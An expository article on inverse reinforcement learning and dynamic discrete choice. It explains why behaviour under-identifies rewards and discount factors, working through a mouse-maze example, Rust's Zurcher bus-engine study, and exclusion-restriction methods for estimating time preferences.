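# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to recover an agent's rewards and time preferences from its behaviour

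## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. This works well for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but a reward for scrambling eggs is hard to write down. With IRL, a designer can instead record someone scrambling eggs and look for a reward that would account for their movements.

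The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Economists have studied the same inference since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to forecast what people will do when a tax or a price changes. Researchers in both fields try to recover a reward function and, less often, a discount factor, which measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. Behaviour alone rarely determines either, so a lot of the technical work is about what else researchers have to assume.

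### A mouse at a fork

A mouse stands at a fork in a maze. It can eat a snack there or walk down a corridor to a larder with better food. After eating in either place, it leaves the maze and nothing further happens.

The four places (fork, corridor, larder, outside) are the *states*. At the fork the mouse has two *actions*, eat and walk on; everywhere else it has only one. The *dynamics* p(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. In this maze these probabilities are all 0 or 1, though most applications involve chance. The *reward* r(s,a), which economists call utility, is the mouse's immediate gain from action a in state s. It is 4 for the snack at the fork, some larger number R in the larder, and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, so a reward two steps away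 counts for γ² times its size. Together these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability with which the mouse takes each action in each state. The *value* V(s) is the discounted total of reward that the mouse can expect from state s onwards, and the *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the same total if it begins with action a:

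Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum runs over the possible next states s'. If γ = 0.9 and R = 6.17, the larder is worth 6.17, the corridor is worth 0.9 × 6.17 ≈ 5.55, and walking on from the fork is worth 0.9 × 5.55 ≈ 5. Eating the snack is worth 4, so a mouse that wants the most reward walks on.

That calculation solved the forward problem by deriving a policy from the discount factor, the reward and the dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026) write this as a map, π = f(γ, r, p), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature. The inverse problem is to work back from π to γ, r and p.

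Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. In 1987 John Rust, who also co-wrote the survey, extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to choices whose consequences arrive later. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. They named the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that this set is large.

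More data does not reduce this ambiguity. As Cao and colleagues point out, an observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy π by counting how often the agent picks each action in each state, and the dynamics p by counting what happens next. The remaining question is which rewards r and discount factors γ are consistent with π and p when both are known exactly. The reward is *identified* if only one answer remains, and *partially identified* if a set of answers remains.

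An agent acts on its beliefs about the dynamics p, which may be wrong, so treating p as known also assumes that those beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. When the reward is known, researchers can sometimes infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the reward is clear (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it). With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could use the servers' choices to recover how the servers thought each serve direction affected their chances.

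### Optimal agents and softmax agents

Inferring reward from behaviour requires a rule that connects them. The simplest rule, which Ng and Russell used, is that the agent is optimal, meaning it always takes an action with the highest Q-value. But people in what looks like the same state often do different things, which a model with one best action cannot explain. An optimal agent's choices also reveal very little about its rewards. If the mouse walks on every time, the observer learns only that γ²R is at least 4, so R is at least 4.94 if γ is 0.9 and at least 16 if γ is 0.5. R has no upper limit in either case.

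A *softmax agent* chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

where the sum runs over all actions b that are open in state s. The temperature α sets how random the choices are. Near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and at very high temperatures it picks nearly at random. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

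log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / α

An observer can work out how much worse an option is from how often the agent picks it. The agent's choices then give an equation for the difference in value instead of only an inequality, which is why nearly all of the more precise results in the field concern agents that sometimes pick the worse option.

There are two accounts of where the wavering comes from. In Rust's, the agent optimises perfectly but responds to small passing shocks to its preferences that it can see and the observer cannot. If those shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the softmax formula drops out. In the machine-learning account the randomness belongs to the agent, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Rawat and Rust show that the two lead to the same formula, with the same definition of value:

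V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

This "soft" value replaces the plain maximum that an optimal agent would use. Some authors keep the plain maximum inside Q and treat the randomness as error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the name Boltzmann-rational for that version. The two versions are the same for the mouse because it never has more than one action to choose from after the fork. We use the soft value from here on.

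### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three sources of ambiguity for an optimal agent. The first is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any action. The second is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change how any two actions compare. The addition has to cover every state, including the one outside the maze, because a bonus that stopped when the mouse left would give it a reason to stay. The third is that the observed behaviour may not distinguish between two rewards that really are different.

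The algebra behind this goes back to Ng and Russell, for rewards that depend only on the state. Write the reward as a list R with one entry per state, P_π for the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, P_a for the table under action a, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

In words, following the policy in any state is worth at least as much as taking action a once and then returning to the policy. Each line is a linear inequality in R, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides. This region always includes R = 0 and any positive multiple of a reward that fits. Adding a constant to R doesn't change the left-hand side.

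Amin and Singh call constant rewards and changes of unit representational, and regard them as superficial because no experiment could detect them. They call the failure to separate different rewards experimental, because more experiments can resolve it. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls separates the two explanations. In one rearranged grid, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

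They show that the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states if the experimenter can set the dynamics at will. The method first finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices. It then offers the agent each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Few experimenters have this much control, but their greedy method still chose a series of informative mazes when the experimenter could only place walls, on 10-by-10 grids where the best square was worth 10. On these grids, the best of many attempts to recover the reward from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

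Some of this ambiguity disappears if the agent is softmax. A constant reward would make it choose at random, so a mouse that walks on 73% of the time cannot have a constant reward. Doubling all the rewards at a fixed α doubles the log-odds, but doubling α as well cancels the change. The observer can therefore fix the unit of reward by setting α = 1, as the example does from here on. A larger ambiguity remains for both optimal and softmax agents.

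### Potential shaping

Attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

*Potential shaping* adds the discounted potential of the next state to the agent's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. This leaves the policy unchanged.

To see why, guess that the new value of each state is the old value minus its potential, V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and put the guess into the formula for Q:

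Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) [V(s') − Φ(s')]

The two sums over Φ(s') cancel, leaving Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action available in state s loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best, and the differences that set a softmax agent's odds do not change. The value computed from Q' is V(s) − Φ(s), which confirms the guess, and these equations have no other solution. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case where every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ).

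The rewards can change a lot without changing the mouse's behaviour. If the corridor has a potential of 10 and everything else has 0, with γ = 0.9 and R = 6.17 as before, walking on from the fork now earns 9 and being in the corridor earns −10. The mouse seems to love setting out and hate the journey. But at the fork, walking on is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 5 and the snack is still worth 4, so the mouse makes the same choice as before.

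The cancellation requires the same γ and the same dynamics in both sums, so two rewards that no observation in the old maze could tell apart can predict different behaviour when the maze changes. Suppose a hole is made in the wall so that walking on from the fork leads straight to the larder. Under the original reward, walking on is now worth 0.9 × 6.17 = 5.56, and the mouse does it 83% of the time. The shaped reward still gives 9 for setting out, but the mouse no longer passes through the corridor where that gain was cancelled, so under this reward it would virtually always walk on.

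In their 1999 paper on shaping, Ng and colleagues attach the extra term to the whole transition, from s by way of a to s', which makes it harmless under any dynamics. The mouse that goes through the hole never enters the corridor, so it never collects the bonus for doing so. The damage comes from averaging the term over next states and recording the result as a property of the action, because that average depends on the old p. However, attaching rewards to transitions also allows reward to be moved among the possible next states, as long as the average for each action stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, given the dynamics, γ and α, a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour determines its reward up to this redistribution and potential shaping.

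### A reward that always fits

For a softmax agent there is one explanation that never fails:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

If every state has value zero under the reward r(s,a) = α log π(a|s), the future term drops out and Q(s,a) equals that reward. The soft value of each state is then α log Σ π(a|s), which is α log 1 = 0 because probabilities sum to 1, so the assumption is consistent. Putting this Q into the softmax formula returns exactly π. This reward therefore explains any behaviour perfectly, at any γ.

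Suppose the mouse walks on 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. The recipe assigns a reward of −0.31 to walking on, −1.31 to eating the snack and 0 to everything else, including the larder. These rewards fit the mouse's behaviour, but they are an absurd account of what it wants. They are a shaped version of the true reward, with the true value function as the potential, so they count the future reward the mouse expected as immediate reward.

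Cao and colleagues prove that every reward that fits has the form

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s')

where v can be any function of the state, and whatever one picks turns out to be the agent's value function. That leaves one free number per state. In the maze there are five rewards to find (two at the fork and one in each other state) and behaviour supplies a single number, the 73%, so four are free. The result holds for every γ, so one policy on its own does not determine the discount factor either. They add that a widely used family of methods, maximum entropy IRL, in effect takes v to be constant, which amounts to assuming an agent that does not look ahead.

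Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so researchers add assumptions to choose between them. They may assume that the reward has a known form with few parameters, or that they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor still fits past behaviour perfectly but can make bad forecasts.

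### Two delays

Now give the observer a good deal of help. All the rewards along the way are known to be 0, the snack is worth 4, α is 1, and the only unknowns are γ and the worth of the larder. The mouse walks on with log-odds 1, so

γ²R − 4 = 1

One equation cannot determine both γ and R. A patient mouse with γ = 0.9 and R = 5/0.81 ≈ 6.17 fits it, and so does an impatient mouse with γ = 0.5 and R = 5/0.25 = 20. We cannot tell them apart from their behaviour at this fork, even though the patient mouse wants the larder about 1.5 times as much as the snack and the impatient one wants it five times as much.

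If the corridor is lengthened so that the larder is four steps away, the larder is worth 0.9⁴ × 6.17 = 4.05 to the patient mouse. This gives log-odds of 0.05, so the mouse walks on about 51% of the time. For the impatient mouse, the larder is worth 0.5⁴ × 20 = 1.25, which gives log-odds of −2.75, so it walks on about 6% of the time. The two mice behaved identically in the shorter corridor, but in this slightly longer one their chances of walking on differ by 45 percentage points.

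The same change cures the ambiguity if the observer gets to watch it. Call the log-odds L₂ at two steps and L₄ at four. Then γ²R = L₂ + 4 and γ⁴R = L₄ + 4, and dividing removes R:

γ² = (L₄ + 4) / (L₂ + 4)

If the mouse drops to 51%, then γ² = 4.05/5 = 0.81, so γ = 0.9. This estimate depends on the assumption that the snack is worth 4. If the snack were worth 1, the same two observations would imply γ = 0.72 and a larder worth 3.81. With observations at a third delay, we would not need to know the snack's worth, because the differences between successive log-odds shrink by the factor γ² each time.

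The division also depends on two other conditions. The reward for reaching the larder must be the same to the mouse however long the corridor is, so that a longer delay changes only how much that reward is discounted. And γ must be the same at every step, which is not true for hyperbolic discounters.

### What the answer is for

This ambiguity matters little if the goal is only for a machine to copy an expert in the same surroundings. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy scores close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. Any reward that fits the behaviour will do, even α log π. The reason to use a reward at all is then practical, since, as Ng and Russell argued, a reward is often a much shorter description of a skill than a complete list of what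 to do in every state.

Learning what the agent values is much harder. A perfect copy of the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether the mouse wants the larder 1.5 times or five times as much as the snack. A wrong discount factor is a problem here even for people who have no interest in the discount factor itself. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 for a mouse whose γ is 0.5 will report 6.17 when the correct figure is 20, although the fit to the mouse's behaviour is perfect. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a mild error in γ, or in the assumed dynamics, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

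Economists usually aim to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed, which they call *counterfactual prediction*. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been among the highest in the world for so long that it is hard to tell from past data what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. They forecast that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Extrapolating from past purchases would not have worked, because those purchases were themselves a response to the high tax. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to forecasting models in 1976, and Cao and colleagues use it to explain why finding a reward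 that fits the observed behaviour is often not enough.

Prediction does not always need the true reward, though. In the mouse's case it depends on what changes.

| Explanation of the 73% | Larder four steps away | Larder two steps away, snack worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, larder worth 6.17 | 51% walk on | 50% walk on |
| γ = 0.5, larder worth 20 | 6% walk on | 50% walk on |
| r = α log π, any γ | 73% walk on | 50% walk on |

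Improving the snack by 1 lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0 under all three explanations, so an observer can forecast the result without knowing which is right. Lengthening the corridor changes how far the mouse must look ahead, so the three explanations lead to different forecasts. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that, in general, some counterfactuals are identified even when the reward and the discount factor are not.

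## Bus engine replacement with the discount factor fixed in advance

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the old engine or install one that his workshop had rebuilt. A replacement cost thousands of dollars, but waiting risked a breakdown on the road, with a tow, a repair and annoyed passengers. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used ten years of these decisions to estimate how costly Zurcher considered each option. The paper became the standard example of dynamic discrete choice.

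Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and the date of every repair. He had replaced 124 engines, on average after 216,000 miles and a little under six years. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, for which Zurcher could also supply the cost of a replacement. Their records contain 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

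### Mileage, costs and shocks

The state x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The two actions are keeping the engine and replacing it. A bus that keeps its engine moves up by 0, 1 or 2 bands in a month, with probabilities of about 35%, 64% and 1%, estimated by counting observed moves. A bus with a replacement engine starts again from band 0.

Keeping the engine has reward −c(x), where c(x) is the extra monthly cost of running a bus in band x rather than one with a new engine. This includes maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost in lost goodwill. Rust had no separate data on these, so he could only infer their sum. Replacing the engine has reward −RC at every mileage. In Rust's preferred version, running costs rise linearly, c(x) = 0.001θx, which leaves two unknown cost parameters, RC and θ.

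Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. If only mileage had mattered, he would have replaced them all at the same cutoff. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things the records left out. For example, a component might have failed, a driver might have reported that the bus was running well, or every service bay might have been full. The model represents these unrecorded factors as shocks, one for each action each month.

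Rust assumed that the shocks follow the extreme value distribution, which leads to softmax choice probabilities, and that this month's shocks carry no information about next month's once the mileage is known. The second assumption, which he admitted was strong, failed his test on the newer buses (models from 1979 to 1983) but passed on the 37 buses from 1975.

### The nested fixed point algorithm

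With the temperature α set to 1, the value of a bus in band x is

V(x) = log [ exp(−c(x) + γ E V(x + j)) + exp(−RC + γ E V(j)) ]

where j is the number of bands that the bus moves up this month and E averages over j. This is the *soft Bellman equation* for Zurcher's problem. It puts the Q-values of the two actions into the formula for the soft value, so V appears on both sides. There are 90 equations, one for each band, and for any γ below 1 exactly one V satisfies them all.

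Rust's *nested fixed point algorithm* finds the costs that make Zurcher's choices most probable:

1. Guess RC and θ, with γ held fixed.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for V. The simplest way is to put any V into the right-hand side, take the result as the new V, and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by γ or less, but with γ = 0.9999 it can take 23,000 rounds to make the error ten times smaller. Rust used a version of Newton's method, which needed two rounds and about a minute on an IBM PC.
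3. Use V to compute the Q-values, and from them the probability of replacement in each band.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the choices that Zurcher actually made. This product is the likelihood. Change RC and θ in the direction that raises it and go back to step 2, until no change raises it further.

The name comes from solving one problem (the fixed point V) inside another (the search for the best costs). The inner problem has to be solved again for every guess at the costs, which is very slow when there are many states. Rawat and Rust describe a shortcut that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. It estimates the choice probabilities from how often people choose each action, then uses them to calculate the future part of Q once, before the search begins. The shortcut is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the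 rewards.

### How forward-looking was Zurcher?

With γ = 0.9999, Rust estimated RC = 11.7 and θ = 4.83 for the newer buses, and RC = 10.1 and θ = 2.29 for the 1975 buses. These numbers are in units of the shocks, so Rust converted them to dollars using Zurcher's accounts, in which replacing an engine in a newer bus cost $9,499. By his calculation, the monthly cost of running a newer bus rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine. For the 1975 buses, the monthly cost rose by only $1.70 per 5,000 miles. This difference explains why Zurcher replaced engines earlier in the newer buses even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

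Rust also tried to estimate γ, but couldn't do so precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 or 0.999999 barely affected the fit, although a monthly γ of 0.98 discounts the future by more than a fifth each year. A higher replacement cost and a lower γ both make Zurcher wait longer to replace an engine, so their effects are hard to tell apart. When Rust let the algorithm choose γ, the estimate drifted towards 1. He therefore fixed γ at 0.9999, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year, and compared the result with a myopic model in which γ = 0 and Zurcher considers only the current month.

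The forward-looking model fitted better than the myopic one. If Zurcher had been myopic, the probability of a gap in fit at least this large would have been 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. When Rust pooled all 104 buses, it fell to about 0.0004, but pooling assumes that old and new buses have the same costs and mileage patterns, and his own tests rejected that assumption.

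In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data for the 1975 buses from the original files and found about ten bus-months in the wrong mileage category. Correcting them raised the probability from 0.053 to 0.078. A later version of the paper repeats all six main tests and reports essentially the same probabilities as Rust. So there is evidence against myopia, but it is not strong for either group of buses on its own.

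It also depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line. Rust tried other shapes, with these log-likelihoods for all 104 buses (closer to zero is better):

| Running cost as a function of mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any function at all | −261.64 | −261.64 |

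The forward-looking model's advantage shrinks as the cost function becomes more flexible. With a cubic cost function, the myopic model fits very slightly better, and with no restriction on the function's shape, the two models fit equally well.

Rust acknowledged this in a footnote and gave a different argument that γ had to be large. Under the myopic model, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. That is most of the price of a replacement, and nobody who knew buses would believe it. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best matched his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, which came from forward-looking models with straight-line or square-root costs, while the myopic curve climbs past 20%. Few buses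 in the records had gone much beyond 300,000 miles, so Zurcher's opinion was better evidence about that range than the data were.

### Demand for engines at other prices

Rust then used the model to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at prices he had never faced. The parts for an engine cost $4,343 for the 1975 buses. At that price the forward-looking and myopic models predict the same demand, because Rust had fitted both to the same purchases. At lower prices the myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one, and at higher prices it predicts fewer.

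A permanent cut in engine prices gives a forward-looking manager less reason to hurry than a myopic one, because he takes into account that engines will also be cheaper next month. The myopic manager considers only that replacing an engine now costs less.

Engine prices, like Danish car taxes, had hardly varied, so many different demand curves would have fitted the past purchases. Rust's approach uses how replacement depends on mileage to get a single curve from the same records. But the curve depends on γ, and he had no purchases at other prices to check it against.

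### Why any discount factor can fit

The tie in the last row of the table follows from a general result. Without further restrictions on the rewards, an observer cannot recover the discount factor from choices, even if they know the dynamics exactly and the anchor action's reward in every state. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to a lemma that Rust proved in 1994 and a proposition that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002.

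The proof is a recipe for constructing the rewards. Take any softmax behaviour π and any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and call the anchor action 0. With α = 1, the softmax formula can be written as

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Behaviour gives the differences between Q-values but not their level, which the anchor supplies. Writing out Q(s,0) in the equation for action 0 and rearranging gives

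V(s) = r(s,0) − log π(0|s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,0) V(s')

Only V is unknown here. There is one linear equation for each state, and since γ is below 1 they have exactly one solution. The rewards of the other actions follow:

r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

This is the form that Cao and colleagues give for every reward that fits, so these rewards reproduce π exactly. The anchor now determines the function v, which is otherwise free. We could have picked any γ, so every γ has a set of rewards that fits perfectly.

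Here is an example with two states, a new engine and an old one. Replacing the engine costs 5 in either state and gives the manager a new engine next month. If he keeps a new engine, it becomes old with probability 0.1. An old engine stays old until he replaces it. Suppose he replaces 1% of new engines and 10% of old ones each month. Replacement is the anchor, with a known reward of −5, and the recipe finds the rewards for keeping an engine:

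| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of having a new engine | −0.39 | −3.95 |
| Value of having an old engine | −2.70 | −6.25 |
| Reward for keeping a new engine | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Reward for keeping an old engine | −2.80 | −0.73 |
| New engines replaced each month | 1% | 1% |
| Old engines replaced each month | 10% | 10% |

An old engine must be very costly for the myopic manager to run, since this month's running cost is his only reason to replace it. The forward-looking manager replaces old engines just as often with a much smaller running cost, because he expects to keep paying it. If the price of a replacement falls from 5 to 3, the myopic manager will replace 45% of old engines each month and the forward-looking one 28%.

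*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) gives the intuition. The current reward and the value of the future depend on the same state. If the current reward can be any function of that state, it can offset any change that a different γ makes to the value of the future.

### What extra assumptions buy

The usual solution is to assume an anchor and a discount factor. Observed behaviour then determines all the other rewards, because each state has one unknown reward for each action other than the anchor and the same number of independent choice probabilities. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe this as the most common approach when there is a single decision-maker. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers often just pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, without much economic justification.

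A second option is to restrict the form of the reward. In 2018 Tatiana Komarova and colleagues showed that if the reward is a weighted sum of known functions, behaviour generally determines both the weights and γ, without an exclusion restriction. Rust's straight line is such a restriction. It uses two parameters to explain behaviour in 90 mileage bands, which is why he could compare γ = 0 with γ = 0.9999. But the answer is only as reliable as the assumed form, and in Rust's data replacing the line with a cubic was enough to remove the evidence against myopia.

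Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that, even with a parametric reward, uncertainty about the distribution of the shocks leaves a range of possible discount factors. If the shocks can follow any continuous distribution, behaviour is consistent with every γ.

A third option is to prefer simple rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies agents whose rewards change during a task. An agent might explore, get thirsty and head for water, then go home. Of all the reward sequences that fit the agent's behaviour, the paper's first method picks one that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the task and keeps the same reward for as long as the behaviour allows. In a 5-by-5 grid where the reward changed five times, the method found all five changes when given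 the exact policy. It needed about 8 million recorded runs to do as well from data, and with 200,000 runs it found only about one of the changes.

Shehab and colleagues' second method looks for low-rank rewards, which combine as few underlying features as possible. They learned a reward this way in an open grid, then used it to predict the agent's behaviour in grids with barriers or sticky squares. In the grid with barriers, the average log-likelihood was −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a standard method that assumes a constant reward. A preference for simplicity can therefore help a great deal in choosing among rewards, at least when the true reward is simple. It doesn't help identify the discount factor, which the method takes as given.

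### When the anchor is wrong

In a one-off choice, the anchor is harmless because adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't affect the choice, so the observer can set any one of the rewards to zero. But in a sequence of choices, the anchor's reward in one state also affects the value of every action that might lead to that state. As Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain, the size of this effect depends on γ and on the dynamics, so a wrong anchor makes the forecast wrong when either of them changes.

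Suppose that in the two-state example γ really is 0.9, but replacing an old engine costs 7 rather than 5, because worn parts take longer to remove. An economist who assumes that it costs 5 will still fit the manager's behaviour exactly, but she will infer rewards of −0.20 for keeping a new engine and −0.73 for keeping an old one, when the true figures are −0.02 and −0.93. If a bad batch of parts then makes new engines five times as likely to wear out each month, with a probability of 0.5, she will predict that the manager replaces 3.1% of old engines each month, but he will replace 1.0%.

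The same problem comes up when economists study firms that enter and leave a market. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki showed that a firm's choices are not enough to separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of staying and the money it recovers on leaving. Economists usually assume that one of the three is zero. If that assumption is wrong, some forecasts are unaffected, but in others the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. The remedy is to use data other than the choices. Myrto Kalouptsidi's study of bulk shipping, for example, used the prices that buyers paid for existing businesses.

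### Random shocks and the entropy bonus

The soft Bellman equation also follows from the machine-learning account, in which a bonus for varied choices takes the place of hidden shocks. The bonus is α times the *entropy* of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it chooses evenly among its actions. In each state, the agent picks π to maximise

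Σ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ]

At the maximum, shifting a small amount of probability from one action to another cannot increase the objective, so the term in brackets must be the same for every action. That makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), which is the softmax formula. The term's common value is α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), the soft value.

Economists' shocks give the same total because the agent sees them before choosing and tends to pick the actions they favour. In the engine example, the manager replaces a new engine only 1% of the time, when the shocks strongly favour replacement. Rawat and Rust show that, with extreme value shocks, the average shock to an action in the months when the agent chooses it is −α log π(a|s). With α = 1, this is 4.6 for replacing a new engine and 0.01 for keeping it. The manager's gain from the shocks, averaged over all his choices, is exactly the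 entropy bonus.

The two accounts still differ about what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and prefer the explanation that people respond to things the observer can't see. They also mention a third interpretation, by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but that model covers only one-off choices.

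The estimation methods also match. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance travelled or the number of engines replaced, and finds the most varied policy that collects as much of each feature, on average, as the expert does. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, computes how much of each feature the resulting policy would collect, and then raises the weights on features that the expert collects more of. Rawat and Rust show that this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, the method Rust used for Zurcher. The algorithm also needs a value of γ in advance. If the features are flexible enough to represent any reward, we cannot tell from the expert's choices whether that value was right.

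## A data set that two discount factors fit equally well

Customers in a petrol company's reward scheme buy petrol more often as they get closer to a reward. A full tank is just as useful to someone with few points as to someone with many, so the extra purchases must come from the prospect of the reward. A customer who thought only about today would ignore her points. Economists often estimate γ from situations like this, where something changes what people can expect later but not what they gain now.

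They call the underlying assumption an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes something (here, the points) from the current reward. Abbring and Daljord take the petrol example from a 2018 study by Rossi, and they also give an example from Medicare Part D, the prescription drug insurance for older Americans. In data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while the total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient at $2,400 pays the same for her next prescription as a patient at $1,000, but she is much closer to losing the subsidy. If she cuts back before reaching the threshold, she is looking ahead.

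The size of a customer's response to an approaching reward may not reveal γ. Suppose she earns a reward R by buying petrol every week without a break, and is sure that she will keep it up. Buying this week is then worth an extra γR to her if the reward is one week away and γ¹⁰R if it is ten weeks away. With γ = 0.35, the distant reward is worth almost nothing, so the difference is 0.35R. With γ = 0.95, the near reward is worth 0.95R and the distant one 0.60R, so the difference is again 0.35R. An observer who knew R and measured this difference perfectly still couldn't tell whether the customer's γ was 0.35 or 0.95.

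### One equation with γ as the only unknown

Abbring and Daljord turn the intuition into an equation. Let action 0 be the anchor, with a reward of 0 in every state, and keep α = 1. For any other action a, the softmax formula gives the log-odds of a against the anchor:

L(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,0)] V(s')

The sum measures how much better the agent's prospects are after action a than after the anchor. Now assume that action a has the same reward in two states, x and y. Subtracting L(y) from L(x) removes that reward:

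L(x) − L(y) = γ Σ D(s') V(s')

where D(s') = [p(s'|x,a) − p(s'|x,0)] − [p(s'|y,a) − p(s'|y,0)].

V is still unknown, but the anchor supplies it, as it did in the recipe for fitting any γ. Write m(s) for −log π(0|s), and P₀ for the table of transition probabilities under the anchor. Then V = m + γP₀V, so V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹m, and the result is Abbring and Daljord's *moment condition*:

L(x) − L(y) = γ D (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m

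- L(x) − L(y) is the response, or how much more the agent favours action a in state x than in state y.
- D lists, for each possible next state, how much more action a raises its probability in x than in y.
- m(s) is what the agent gains on average from being free to choose in state s instead of having to take the anchor. It is close to zero in states where the agent nearly always takes the anchor anyway.
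- (I − γP₀)⁻¹ equals I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …, so it adds up these gains, suitably discounted, along the path that the agent would follow if it took the anchor at every step.

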